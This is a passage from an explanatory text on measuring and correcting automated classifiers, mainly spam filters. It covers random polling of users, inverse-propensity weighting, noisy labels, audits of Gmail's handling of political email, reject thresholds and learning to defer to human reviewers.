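Model judges are cheap, and on some tasks they are better than the people developers would otherwise hire. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included labeling a text's relevance, position, topic and framing of an issue. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, and separate runs of it agreed more often than crowd workers or trained annotators did with one another. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price.

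These tasks involve sorting short texts into categories, much as a spam filter does. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) notes that most studies in which models match crowd workers use such tasks, and that few require complex judgement.

There is some evidence for harder tasks. The three models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a check agreed with human graders on medical and scientific rubrics about as well as human graders agree with one another. This result is for leading models grading individual answers against written criteria. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 18 judges had balanced accuracy from 55.65% to 84.81% on the harder half of the criteria that judges disputed, where guessing would score 50%.

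Agreement with people is also an easy test to pass when people disagree with each other. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, all three raters gave the same mark 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most answers were good, so raters would often have matched by chance.

Consistency can be a weakness too. If nine workers each misjudge a random 20% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on only about 2%. A model that always misjudges the same 10% of pairs is still wrong on 10% however often a developer asks it. At Gilardi and colleagues' prices, nine crowd labels would cost about 270 times as much as one from ChatGPT, so the model is the better choice when its mistakes are harmless. But in training, a chatbot can learn to exploit mistakes that the judge repeats.

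### Keeping fresh human labels

Developers can limit over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes, because its latest answers are the least like those the old reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. By that formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

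Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of collecting comparisons and training a new reward model, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only those from the latest round. They describe repeated collection as widespread in industry, but they tested it on a very small chatbot, with simulated raters that did not reproduce human fatigue or changes of opinion.

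Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon Web Services describe in detail how a developer now collects human ratings. An in-house team trained on written guidelines rated every answer. The researchers mixed in answers with deliberate faults, removed raters who repeatedly missed the faults, and had others redo their work. A more expert team separately rated 210 randomly chosen answers, and the first team's ratings matched the expert team's 91% of the time on average.

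Amazon's researchers used these ratings to test model judges, not to train a chatbot. They suggest that a developer with only a few human ratings should spread them across each quality being judged, such as correctness or concision, and across answers from models inside and outside the judge's family. The developer can then estimate the judge's bias and subtract it from the scores that no person will check.

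## Random samples and outside audits that reveal hidden errors

The most direct way to find the good mail that a filter blocks is to pick some messages before the filter classifies them and have a person label them. The sample then includes both blocked and delivered mail. Rounthwaite and colleagues described such a system in a patent they filed for Microsoft in 2003, and Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, later ran a version of it.

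### How Microsoft polled its users

The system works as follows.

1. When a message arrives, the mail server checks whether the recipient is on a panel of users who vote on their own mail.
2. If so, the server decides at random whether to use the message as a poll. It does this before any filter can delete the message or move it to the spam folder.
3. The server copies the message, marks the copy as a poll, adds buttons for "spam" and "not spam", and puts the copy in the recipient's inbox. The original goes wherever the filter would normally send it.
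4. The vote goes into a central database, together with the verdict of the existing filter.
5. The operator regularly trains a new filter on the votes.

User corrections can make a filter look more precise than a random sample would. In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 messages the filter blocked were good, but users rescued only two, so its precision appeared to be 99.8%. If the server had polled recipients on a random 100 of those 1,000 messages and they had voted carefully, about five votes would have been "not spam", and the operator would have seen that precision was about 95%. Polling also avoids counting silence as agreement, because if a user ignores a poll, the system has no label for that message and can ask again.

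In the patent, the server limits how often it polls each person, for example to one message in ten and no more than one every two hours. Without a limit, a spammer could open an account, send it millions of spam messages and label them all as good. Rounthwaite and colleagues also suggest choosing the panel only from paying customers, which makes this kind of attack more expensive.

According to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, Microsoft chose Hotmail's panel by inviting random users who had held an account for at least six months, and it didn't accept volunteers. It then sent panelists some of their own mail under the subject line "Junk E-mail Classification". The panel covered 200 countries, and 60% of its members used Hotmail in a language other than English. Random invitations keep out marketers and campaigners who would volunteer to influence the results, but people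 who accept an invitation may still differ from those who ignore it.

Some mail never reaches the panel. Servers often refuse all mail from blacklisted addresses, and the system discards infected messages or removes their viruses. A panel like this would not have discovered that Gmail was rejecting nearly all mail from Murenin's domain.

### Balancing polls with spam traps

Votes are scarce, so the patent's method also uses mail sent to spam traps. The traps receive a lot of spam and almost no good mail, so their messages would distort the training data. In an example adapted from the patent, ten users each receive 50 good and 50 spam messages and vote on a tenth of them. Ten traps each receive 50 spam messages, all of which become training examples.

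| Source | Good examples | Spam examples | Weight given to each spam example | Spam after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Traps | 0 | 500 | 0.05 | 25 |

Weighting makes the amounts of spam and good mail equal in the training data, as they are in the users' real mail. Without weighting, the training data would contain eleven times as much spam as good mail. A naive Bayes filter that used that ratio as its starting odds would multiply every message's odds of being spam by eleven, and the score of the note "Are you free for a meeting?" would rise from 0.385 to 0.873.

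Rounthwaite and colleagues also allow ordinary "report spam" clicks as training data, but weight them less or differently, partly because users can report only mail that the filter let through.

### Checking the voters

Some voters are careless or dishonest, and the patent describes several ways to find them. The operator can train a filter on everyone else's votes and count how often its classifications differ from the suspected voter's. The operator can also send voters test messages that an expert has already classified.

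A filter that ignores users who often disagree with it can lose the people best placed to correct its errors. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) simulates a classifier that keeps a trust score for each user, the share of that user's labels that match its own. After three rounds, the classifier ignores anyone who scores below 0.3. This helped it discard feedback from users who answered at random. But the simulation assigned documents to users at random, so no user saw only the kind of document the classifier handled worst.

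Suppose a filter wrongly blocks most mail in Welsh. A Welsh speaker who votes correctly might agree with it on only 20% of her polls, and this rule would drop her. Test messages avoid this problem if someone who knows Welsh has classified them. Under the patent, the operator can also inspect suspicious votes by hand instead of discarding them automatically.

### Why a message can count as 100

A random sample allows an operator to estimate errors it hasn't seen, because it knows how likely each message was to enter the sample. If the probability was 0.01, each labelled message stands for 100 messages and gets a weight of 100. This method is inverse-propensity weighting, and its general rule is

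weight = 1 / p

where p is the probability that a person labels the case. The correction for police records described earlier uses the same principle, by counting crimes for less where patrols are more frequent.

To estimate how many good messages the filter has blocked, the operator adds up the weights of the sampled blocked messages that turn out to be good. Each good blocked message has a probability p of being sampled and adding 1/p to the total, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore p × 1/p = 1, while spam contributes 0. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true number, as long as p is above zero.

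A single estimate can still be far off. Each good message adds either 0 or 1/p to the estimate, with variance (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 0.1, 99 when p is 0.01 and 999 when p is 0.001. The table shows the effect for a filter that has blocked 300,000 messages, 300 of them good.

| Probability of labelling | Messages labelled | Weight | Good messages found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 300 | Chance of finding none |
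|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 10 | 30 | 52 | Almost zero |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 100 | 3 | 172 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 547 | 74% |

"Typical error" is the standard deviation. The estimate in the last row is usually 0, and it is unbiased only because occasional values of 1,000 or more offset the zeros.

The operator can get a more accurate estimate from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose 250 of the 300 good messages are among the 20,000 with scores just above the threshold. If people label 1,000 of those and 2,000 of the other 280,000, each labelled message counts as 20 messages in the first group and 140 in the second, and the estimate's typical error falls from 172 to 108. A uniform sample would need about 7,500 labels to be as accurate.

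Weights also correct for the limits on polling. A user who receives 20 messages a day gets two polls, each representing ten messages. A user who receives 1,000 a day gets at most twelve, so each represents about 83.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose people label 3,000 randomly chosen blocked messages and find no good mail among them. If a share r of all blocked mail were good, the probability of this result would be

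(1 − r)^3,000

If 0.1% of blocked mail were good, a random sample of 3,000 blocked messages would contain no good mail about 5% of the time, and a higher rate would make that less likely. An operator who finds no good mail in such a sample can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of blocked mail is good. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 labeled messages with no good mail among them.

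The 0.1% is a share of blocked mail, not of good mail. If the filter blocked 300,000 messages and delivered 50,000 good ones, it blocked up to 300, or 0.6%, of about 50,300 good messages.

The result also applies only to blocked mail as a whole. If 30 of the 3,000 messages were in Welsh, finding no good mail among them shows only that less than about 10% of the blocked Welsh mail was good. An operator who wants to know how the filter treats a small group has to sample more of that group's mail.

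### What exploration costs

Labelling a blocked email usually takes only a few seconds of reading. The recipient is the best person to do it, because a paid reviewer would be reading a stranger's mail. But a polled message may be a scam. If 150 of 3,000 polled messages ask for a password and one recipient in 50 provides it, three people lose their accounts. Marking the messages as polls and disabling their links should reduce that number.

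Random sampling costs more when the only way to learn the true answer is to act on the case. Suppose a lender's model rejects 10,000 applicants, and the lender gives a random 100 of them $5,000 loans anyway. If 30 repay nothing, the lender loses $150,000. That may be a reasonable price for finding out whether the model wrongly rejects thousands of people, though the 30 borrowers also end up with debts they can't repay.

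A hospital shouldn't estimate a program's error rate by sending home a random 100 of the 10,000 patients the program identified as needing urgent care, because some of them could die. Similarly, an email provider shouldn't deliver working malware to find out whether its virus scanner is accurate.

There are often safer ways to find the correct label. A security team can open a suspicious attachment on an isolated computer, and a second doctor can examine a random sample of patients without seeing the program's verdict. A hospital might also randomise treatment only for patients whose doctors are undecided. But p is zero for every case the operator refuses to explore, so no weight can make up for the missing labels, and the operator must treat the error rate among those cases as unknown.

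### Why reports and appeals can't replace a sample

User reports and appeals are cheaper than polls, but nobody knows how likely a mistake is to lead to one. If users rescue 40 messages from their spam folders, the filter may have blocked 80 good messages, of which users noticed half, or 4,000, of which they noticed 1%. Each rescued message should count as 2 wrongly blocked messages in the first case and 100 in the second, but the reports don't show which case applies.

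Appeals have the same problem, because they come only from people who know about a decision and choose to contest it.

A random sample of blocked mail makes user reports more useful because it lets the operator estimate what share of the errors users report. If the sample suggests that the filter blocked 300 good messages in a week and users rescued 12 of them, users are reporting about 4% of these errors. The operator can then watch the reports for sudden changes between samples, as long as it occasionally checks that the share is still about 4%.

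User reports can also be wrong. In Microsoft's *The Merits and Hazards of Two-Point Filtering*, an employee with long experience of classifying spam argues against training filters on unverified user reports. He writes that users very often mark spam as legitimate and less often mark legitimate mail as spam. The errors may be corrected as more people report, but customers lose mail in the meantime. He would prefer fewer, more careful labellers.

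### When the filter is more accurate than its labellers

Random selection ensures that people label the right messages, but they still make mistakes. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) found that users and outside judges made more labelling errors than the best filters, even when the filters were trained on the same kind of labels.

A filter can correctly classify messages that people mislabelled, because scattered mistakes largely cancel out. If people wrongly mark 5% of "free money" scams as good, the other 95% are still marked as spam, so the filter treats them all as spam.

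Cormack and Kołcz used 80,476 messages from a public collection, with three sets of labels. The organisers of the spam trials at the Text Retrieval Conference had labelled the messages carefully. For each message, the researchers also drew two labels at random from those that online volunteers had supplied. They trained 17 filters on the first set of volunteer labels, and the best one had these error rates:

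| Labels used as the correct answers | Measured error of the best filter |
|---|---|
| Second set of volunteer labels | 6.76% |
| Organisers' labels | 1.82% |
| Combined verdict of all the filters | 0.85% |

To find out which of two sets of labels was more accurate, the researchers took the messages on which the two disagreed and checked which set a third set agreed with more often. For example, the first volunteer labels differed from the organisers' labels on 5,535 messages, and the second volunteer labels matched the organisers' on 4,068 of them. The third set can be less accurate than either of the others, as long as it is independent of them and right more often than not. By the same test, the best filter was more accurate than the organisers' labels.

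The 0.85% figure is less certain than the ranking. Cormack and Kołcz warn of possible "group think": all the filters rely on the text of the message, so they could share some mistakes, which the combined verdict would count as correct. Using the organisers' labels alone, Cormack and Kołcz could say only that the best filter's true error rate was probably between 0.9% and 3.6%.

A filter's measured error depends partly on mistakes in the labels used to test it. If a filter is wrong on 0.5% of messages and the labels are wrong on 6%, its measured error will fall between 5.5%, when every filter mistake coincides with a label mistake, and 6.5%, when none do. A filter that is wrong on 1% of messages would have a measured error between 5% and 7%, so it could look better than the first one.

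Human labels are also a flawed measure of a filter's accuracy when they come from a random poll. Cormack and Kołcz tested filters on 198,574 messages that a large email provider had selected at random and the recipients had labelled on request. The lowest error rate measured was 4.49% against the recipients' labels and 1.07% against the filters' combined classifications.

Voters' mistakes matter most when the filter's real errors are rare. Suppose a sample of 3,000 blocked messages contains 3 good ones, and voters get a random 3% of messages wrong. They will mark about 93 messages as good, 90 of them spam, and the filter will seem to make 31 times as many errors as it really does. If different people recheck just those 93, about six will remain, and a third check will leave about three. The two extra checks take only about 100 votes. But rechecking doesn't help with a scam that fools everybody,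 and it requires showing somebody's mail to other people.

### Mail on which people disagree

Voters sometimes disagree without anyone being wrong. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) defines gray mail as messages that different users could reasonably consider spam or good. Examples might include a shop's weekly offers or a charity's appeals.

If 60% of a newsletter's recipients want it and 40% don't, a filter that treats everybody alike will be wrong for at least 40% of them, however much training data it has. The remedy in the 2008 paper is to combine the shared filter with a simple model of each user's preferences. This combination caught up to 40% more of the spam in gray mail while keeping false positives low.

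Gray mail, which some recipients want and others consider spam, makes it harder to say what an error is. Cormack and Kołcz define the correct label as the majority opinion of all users, so they would count the minority as mistaken about their own mail. That definition is sensible for a fake bank message but not for a newsletter. Microsoft's polls partly avoid the problem because recipients vote on messages addressed to them, so a provider could record the same newsletter as good mail for one person and spam for another.

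### Auditing a filter from outside

People outside an email provider can't sample its users' mail, but they can send or subscribe to mail and see where it ends up. Lyris did this in 2006, when it counted how many legitimate newsletters missed the inbox. Virus Bulletin reports that European internet providers filtered out less than 0.1% of the newsletters, while American providers filtered out more than 3%.

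An individual can also audit a filter with their own mail. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh forwarded one person's email to a leading webmail service from July 2008 to March 2009. The service sent 4.2% of the good messages to the spam folder. Surprised, the researchers checked one month by hand and confirmed that all of the roughly 30 good messages recorded as misfiled had gone to the spam folder. The result is for one person who never used the service's feedback buttons, so it doesn't show how much good mail a typical customer lost.

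*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) is the largest published audit of political email. The researchers created 102 new accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates in the 2020 American elections. They collected 318,108 emails from July to November 2020. Because every message came from a list the account had joined, the researchers knew it was solicited without needing a provider's labels.

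In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of emails from Republican candidates to spam, compared with 8.2% from Democrats. Outlook sent 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican emails to spam. Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats. The age, sex and apparent ethnicity of the account holder made no difference.

Republican and Democratic emails might have differed in ways that have nothing to do with politics. Iqbal and colleagues therefore compared emails that were similar in length, number of links and use of capital letters, and separately compared emails on similar topics. The gaps in spam rates changed little in most comparisons, and Gmail's never fell below 40 percentage points.

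They also tested how the filters responded to users' actions, using four accounts per service for each kind of action. Reading the emails changed very little, but moving them had a large effect on Gmail.

| What the account holder did | Democratic emails Gmail sent to spam | Republican emails Gmail sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved everything from the inbox to spam, five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
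| Moved everything from spam to the inbox, five times | 0% | 5.3% |

A Republican supporter who regularly moved campaign emails out of spam would therefore have received nearly all of them. Outlook's spam rates changed far less, falling by only about 5 to 8 points when users moved everything to the inbox.

The study is strong evidence that the filters treated the parties' mail differently, but it can't show why. The researchers matched emails by content, but couldn't see the sender reputations and reports from other people that Gmail also uses. If recipients reported Republican emails more often, perhaps because campaigns were writing to people who hadn't signed up, Gmail's reputation system could produce a large gap without any rule about politics. Gmail also filtered a larger share of each party's emails in weeks when that party sent more of them.

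Google could test this explanation by asking a random sample of recipients from both parties' lists, including those whose copies went to spam, whether they wanted the message. If recipients wanted the blocked Republican emails about as often as the delivered Democratic ones, the filter was making more errors against Republicans. If they mostly called the blocked emails spam, the gap reflected their preferences.

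### The dispute over political email

Google's explanation matches the reputation theory. According to Fortune (2022), a spokesperson said that Google doesn't filter emails by political affiliation and that Gmail's filters "reflect users' actions". That may be accurate, but users' actions also depend on the filter, because few people open the spam folder to retrieve a campaign email.

In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google for diverting its emails to spam. Goldman (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* that the 2022 study was central to the RNC's claim of bias, and that its researchers objected to how the RNC had interpreted it. The Federal Election Commission had rejected a related complaint that the filtering was an illegal contribution to Democrats. According to TechYes' *Judge dismisses republican national committee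 gmail spam case*, the commission accepted that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. Huang reports that a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit twice, the second time without permission to refile.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* on 16 January 2026, mostly because Google filters mail as a service to its users and the RNC had not claimed to be one. The judges also thought that making Google liable to senders could discourage useful spam filtering. They refused an injunction because the RNC itself said the problem had stopped in October 2022. They were deciding whether the RNC's claims had a basis in California law, so they didn't rule on whether the filter was biased.

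In August 2025 a Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory, complained that Gmail was flagging links to WinRed, a Republican donation site, but not to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. The New York Post reported the firm's memo, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission then cited the newspaper's story (Krebs on Security, 2025). In his letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025) warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice. He relied on press reports and complaints and offered no measurements of his own. Google replied that its filters apply equally to all senders regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

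A filter can apply the same rule to everyone and still block much more of one party's mail. *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, describes a 2026 study from the universities of Iowa and Alabama. The study estimates that Republicans lost $117 million in donations during two periods of 2025 when Gmail diverted their emails. Delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using an outside blocklist in September 2025, which suggests that the blocklist was at least part of the cause and that anyone who sent a listed link would have had the same problem. Google disputes the study's methods, and The Blaze acknowledges that the study doesn't establish political bias as the cause.

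*Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* (Campbell, 2026) describes a Google programme, beginning on 8 September 2026, in which verified political committees skip the filter as long as recipients mark less than 0.3% of their mail as spam. This largely removes the one-sided feedback for those senders, because their emails reach the inbox. But the 0.3% limit counts only emails that recipients report. If 40% of recipients don't want a campaign's emails and one in 200 of those reports each message, the complaint rate is 0.2% and the emails keep arriving.

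## Sending uncertain cases to people

An operator can estimate how many errors a filter makes from a random sample of its decisions, but people check only a few messages this way. For people to prevent errors too, the filter can decide the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a person. Handing over a case this way is called deferral.

### SpamBayes and its "unsure" folder

SpamBayes is a free filter that Tim Peters and other Python programmers began writing in August 2002, soon after Graham published his essay. They started with Graham's method of combining the evidence from words. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, this method gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, including the ones it misclassified, so the scores could not be used to spot likely errors.

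The programmers replaced it with a method that Gary Robinson suggested, which gives each message two numbers. S measures how well the message fits the spam the filter has seen, and H measures how well it fits the good mail. The average of S and 1 − H has the right properties for a score, as these invented figures show.

| Message | S | H | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical spam | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.985 | Spam |
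| Typical good mail | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.015 | Good |
| Strong evidence both ways | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.51 | Unsure |
| Unlike anything seen before | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 | Unsure |

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys classifiers that can decline to decide, and distinguishes two reasons for doing so. A case can be ambiguous because the evidence conflicts, or novel because the training data contained little like it.

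By default, SpamBayes marks messages scoring between 0.20 and 0.90 as unsure. It requires a more extreme score to call a message spam than to call it good, because blocking good mail is the worse mistake. *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* (Meyer, 2005) reports that 1% to 5% of messages are typically unsure, and that users typically have no false positives because the would-be false positives land in the unsure folder. Meyer, a SpamBayes developer, was describing ordinary use, not a controlled test.

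Suppose a user receives 1,000 messages, 600 of them spam, and the filter marks 3% as unsure. The user looks through those 30 messages instead of a spam folder of about 600, but has more messages to sort by hand, because a filter without the unsure folder would probably make fewer than 30 errors.

Peters (2002), in *spamprob combining*, tested the method on 20,000 good messages and 14,000 spam messages. With a single threshold of 0.70, it made 14 errors. Only 26 of the 34,000 messages scored between 0.50 and 0.80, and a person who checked them would have caught 9 of the 14 errors. With Graham's method, every error scored almost exactly 0 or 1, so checking messages with middle scores would not have caught any of them.

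Users also supply training labels when they sort the unsure folder. Montanaro (2003), in *ham/unsure/spam split*, describes training his filter on every unsure message and a few of the others. Some unsure messages are good mail that a two-way filter would have blocked, so deferring them to the user partly makes up for one-sided feedback. For example, the first advertisement from a shop the user buys from often scores as unsure, and the filter quickly learns to recognise the shop's mail after training on it.

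### Chow's rule

How wide the unsure range should be depends on the losses that errors and reviews cause. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to a 1957 paper by Chow. In its general form, the rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose blocking a good message costs 10, passing a spam message costs 1 and a review costs 0.3. Let p be the probability that the message is spam. The expected costs are

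pass: p × 1

block: (1 − p) × 10

review: 0.3

Passing a message has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when p, the probability that it is spam, is below 0.30. Blocking it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 10 × (1 − p) is below 0.3, which means p is above 0.97. The filter should send messages with p between 0.30 and 0.97 to a person.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly block a good message in one review out of 50, that adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 to the average cost of a review, raising it to 0.5 and shrinking the range for review to 0.50–0.95. The table applies both ranges to messages from earlier examples, treating their scores as true probabilities.

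| Message | p | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | If a review costs 0.3 | If a review costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you free for a meeting?" | 0.385 | 0.385 | 6.15 | Review | Pass |
| Free money in the travel budget | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.74 | Review | Review |
| Only telling words "free" and "money" | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.10 | Block | Block |

If a review costs more than about 0.91, it is never the cheapest action, so the filter should block every message with a spam probability above 10/11 (about 0.91) and pass the rest. Yih, Goodman and Hulten derive this two-way threshold from the same kind of costs in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*.

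Chow's rule needs p to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 90% of the messages given a probability of 0.9 are spam. Naive Bayes scores are usually too close to 0 or 1. If only 90% of the messages that score 0.98 are spam, a filter following the rule still blocks them, at an average cost of 1 each, more than three times the cost of a review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

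*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, though, that the filter only needs to determine which side of each limit a case falls on, so confusing 0.98 with 0.999 does no harm here. An operator can also find the limits by experiment. SpamAssassin comes with a script, modelled on SpamBayes' testing method, that runs a filter on labelled mail, assigns a penalty to each false positive, false negative and unsure message, and finds the limits with the lowest total.

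### Learning what the reviewer is good at

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, but a reviewer may be excellent with newsletters and poor with fake invoices. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program known to be bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, which should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

They call their solution learning to defer. The developer trains the classifier and the choice of when to defer together, to make this total as small as possible:

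(classifier's errors on the cases it keeps) + (person's errors on the cases it defers) + (a charge for each deferral)

If the person makes errors at the same rate on every kind of case, this is equivalent to the older approach, which assigns the same penalty to every review.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when only the number of errors matters, a classifier should defer to a person whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. Suppose a filter is 85% sure about both an invoice and a newsletter, and reviewers correctly label 75% of such invoices and 97% of such newsletters. The filter should decide the invoice itself and send the newsletter to a reviewer. A rule based only on the filter's confidence would treat them alike.

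Training the classifier together with the rule that sends cases to people lets the classifier concentrate on cases that people handle badly. This helps most when data is scarce. In one experiment on sorting small pictures into ten categories, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person who was always right about five categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, their method got 70.1% of the decisions right. Training the classifier separately and then comparing its confidence with the person's got 62.3% right.

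The method needs the correct answer for each training case and a record of what the person decided. For a spam filter, an ordinary reviewer and a more reliable one would both have to label each training message. Because this is expensive, Mozannar and Sontag also tried a version that uses a small sample to learn when the person is likely to be wrong, then fills in the rest of the record. They used real workers' labels to simulate a typical crowd worker, who was right 95.2% of the time.

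| Method | Correct decisions overall | Decided by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | 96.3% | 52% |
| Comparing confidence | 95.1% | 79% |

For every 10,000 pictures, learning to defer made 120 fewer errors but sent about 2,800 more pictures to the person, or about 23 extra reviews for each error avoided. If each review counts as 0.3, those reviews add up to about 7, which would be justified to avoid blocking a good message but not to keep out a spam message. The training had no penalty for asking the person, and adding one would have reduced the number of deferrals.

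The people in these experiments were mostly simulated. Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants and made their simulated judge unreliable about younger ones. The judge was less accurate overall than the classifier, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, because the classifier deferred more of the older defendants' cases to the judge. However, the researchers had also given the simulated judge information about which defendants went on to commit violent crimes, which is part of the outcome being predicted. The experiment shows that the method can use a person's advantage over the classifier, but not that real judges have such an advantage.

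Better accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They measured the gap between how often harmless tweets were flagged when written in African-American English and when not. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated person, but 0.449 for the two together when the classifier deferred by comparing confidence. This could happen if the classifier mostly defers tweets from the group it already treats better, since those tweets then benefit most from the person's judgement. Learning to defer did not reduce the gap significantly.

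Newer papers cover conditions closer to those of a real review team. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) deals with several experts and a limited budget, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) with experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) with advice that depends on the expert.

### Errors the filter is sure about

Neither Chow's rule nor learning to defer helps when the filter is confident and wrong. In Peters' test, two good messages scored far above the middle range. One, which quoted a Nigerian scam, scored 0.9999999. The other, a short question followed by a long signature added by the sender's employer, scored 0.973. Peters doubted that any usable method could move them into the middle range without filling it with correctly classified mail.

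A filter that asks for labels only when it is unsure can also keep making confident errors, because it never receives the labels that would correct them. Sculley (2007) describes such a filter as "never in doubt, but never correct" in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*.

It didn't happen in Sculley's own tests, on two public collections with 92,189 and 37,822 messages. He explains that filters that learn a little from each message tend to make unsure mistakes before confident ones, so people can correct them in time. These filters performed as well as filters trained on randomly selected messages, with as little as a tenth of the labels. This is reassuring for a filter that starts untrained and gets correct labels from the beginning, but less so for the self-trained filter that learned 100 wrong labels about the travel budget. That filter now scores those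 messages at 0.998, so Chow's rule would block them without a review.

Sculley also tested a safer rule, which asks for a label with probability

b / (b + d)

where d is the message's distance from the line between spam and good mail, and b is a number the operator chooses. If b is 0.1, the filter always asks about a message on the line, asks about half of those at a distance of 0.1, and asks about one in ten at 0.9. Every message has some chance of reaching a person, as in a random poll, so the operator can weight the answers to estimate the confident errors. The price was that this rule often needed several times as many labels as one that asked only about messages close to the line.

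### A reviewer who sees only hard cases

Deferral raises the reviewer's error rate by leaving only the hard messages. Suppose a reviewer who reads all 10,000 of a company's messages is wrong about 1% of the 9,500 easy ones and 30% of the 500 hard ones, for a total of 245 errors, or about 2.5%. Once the filter decides the easy messages, the same reviewer is wrong about 30% of the messages that remain. An operator who still assumes a 2.5% error rate will send too many messages to people.

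Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of message avoids this mistake, but the reviewer's accuracy may change. It could rise because the reviewer has more time for each message, or fall because the reviewer no longer gets practice from ordinary mail. Meyer notes that the unsure range tends to contain more spam than good mail, so a reviewer could also get into the habit of answering "spam". Madras and colleagues assume the person does not change, and the simulated people in both sets of experiments performed the same whichever cases they received. An operator therefore has to measure reviewers again after deferral begins.

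### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but it did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small difference.

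| Type of result | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

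Two tasks from one experiment show why it matters whether people or the AI are better. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. If the mistakes of people and AI were independent, a team that always knew whom to trust would have scored 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

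This is a reason not to have people approve every decision of an accurate spam filter. It is weaker evidence about deferral, because in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it remains unclear whether dividing the work this way improves results.

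The results also varied widely, and all of them predate today's models. Stronger AI should outperform people on more tasks, and the analysis found losses on tasks where AI was already better.

### Deciding first, and planted cases

Many designers try to improve joint decisions by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither had a significant effect. Having the reviewer decide before seeing the filter's classification addresses automation bias more directly.

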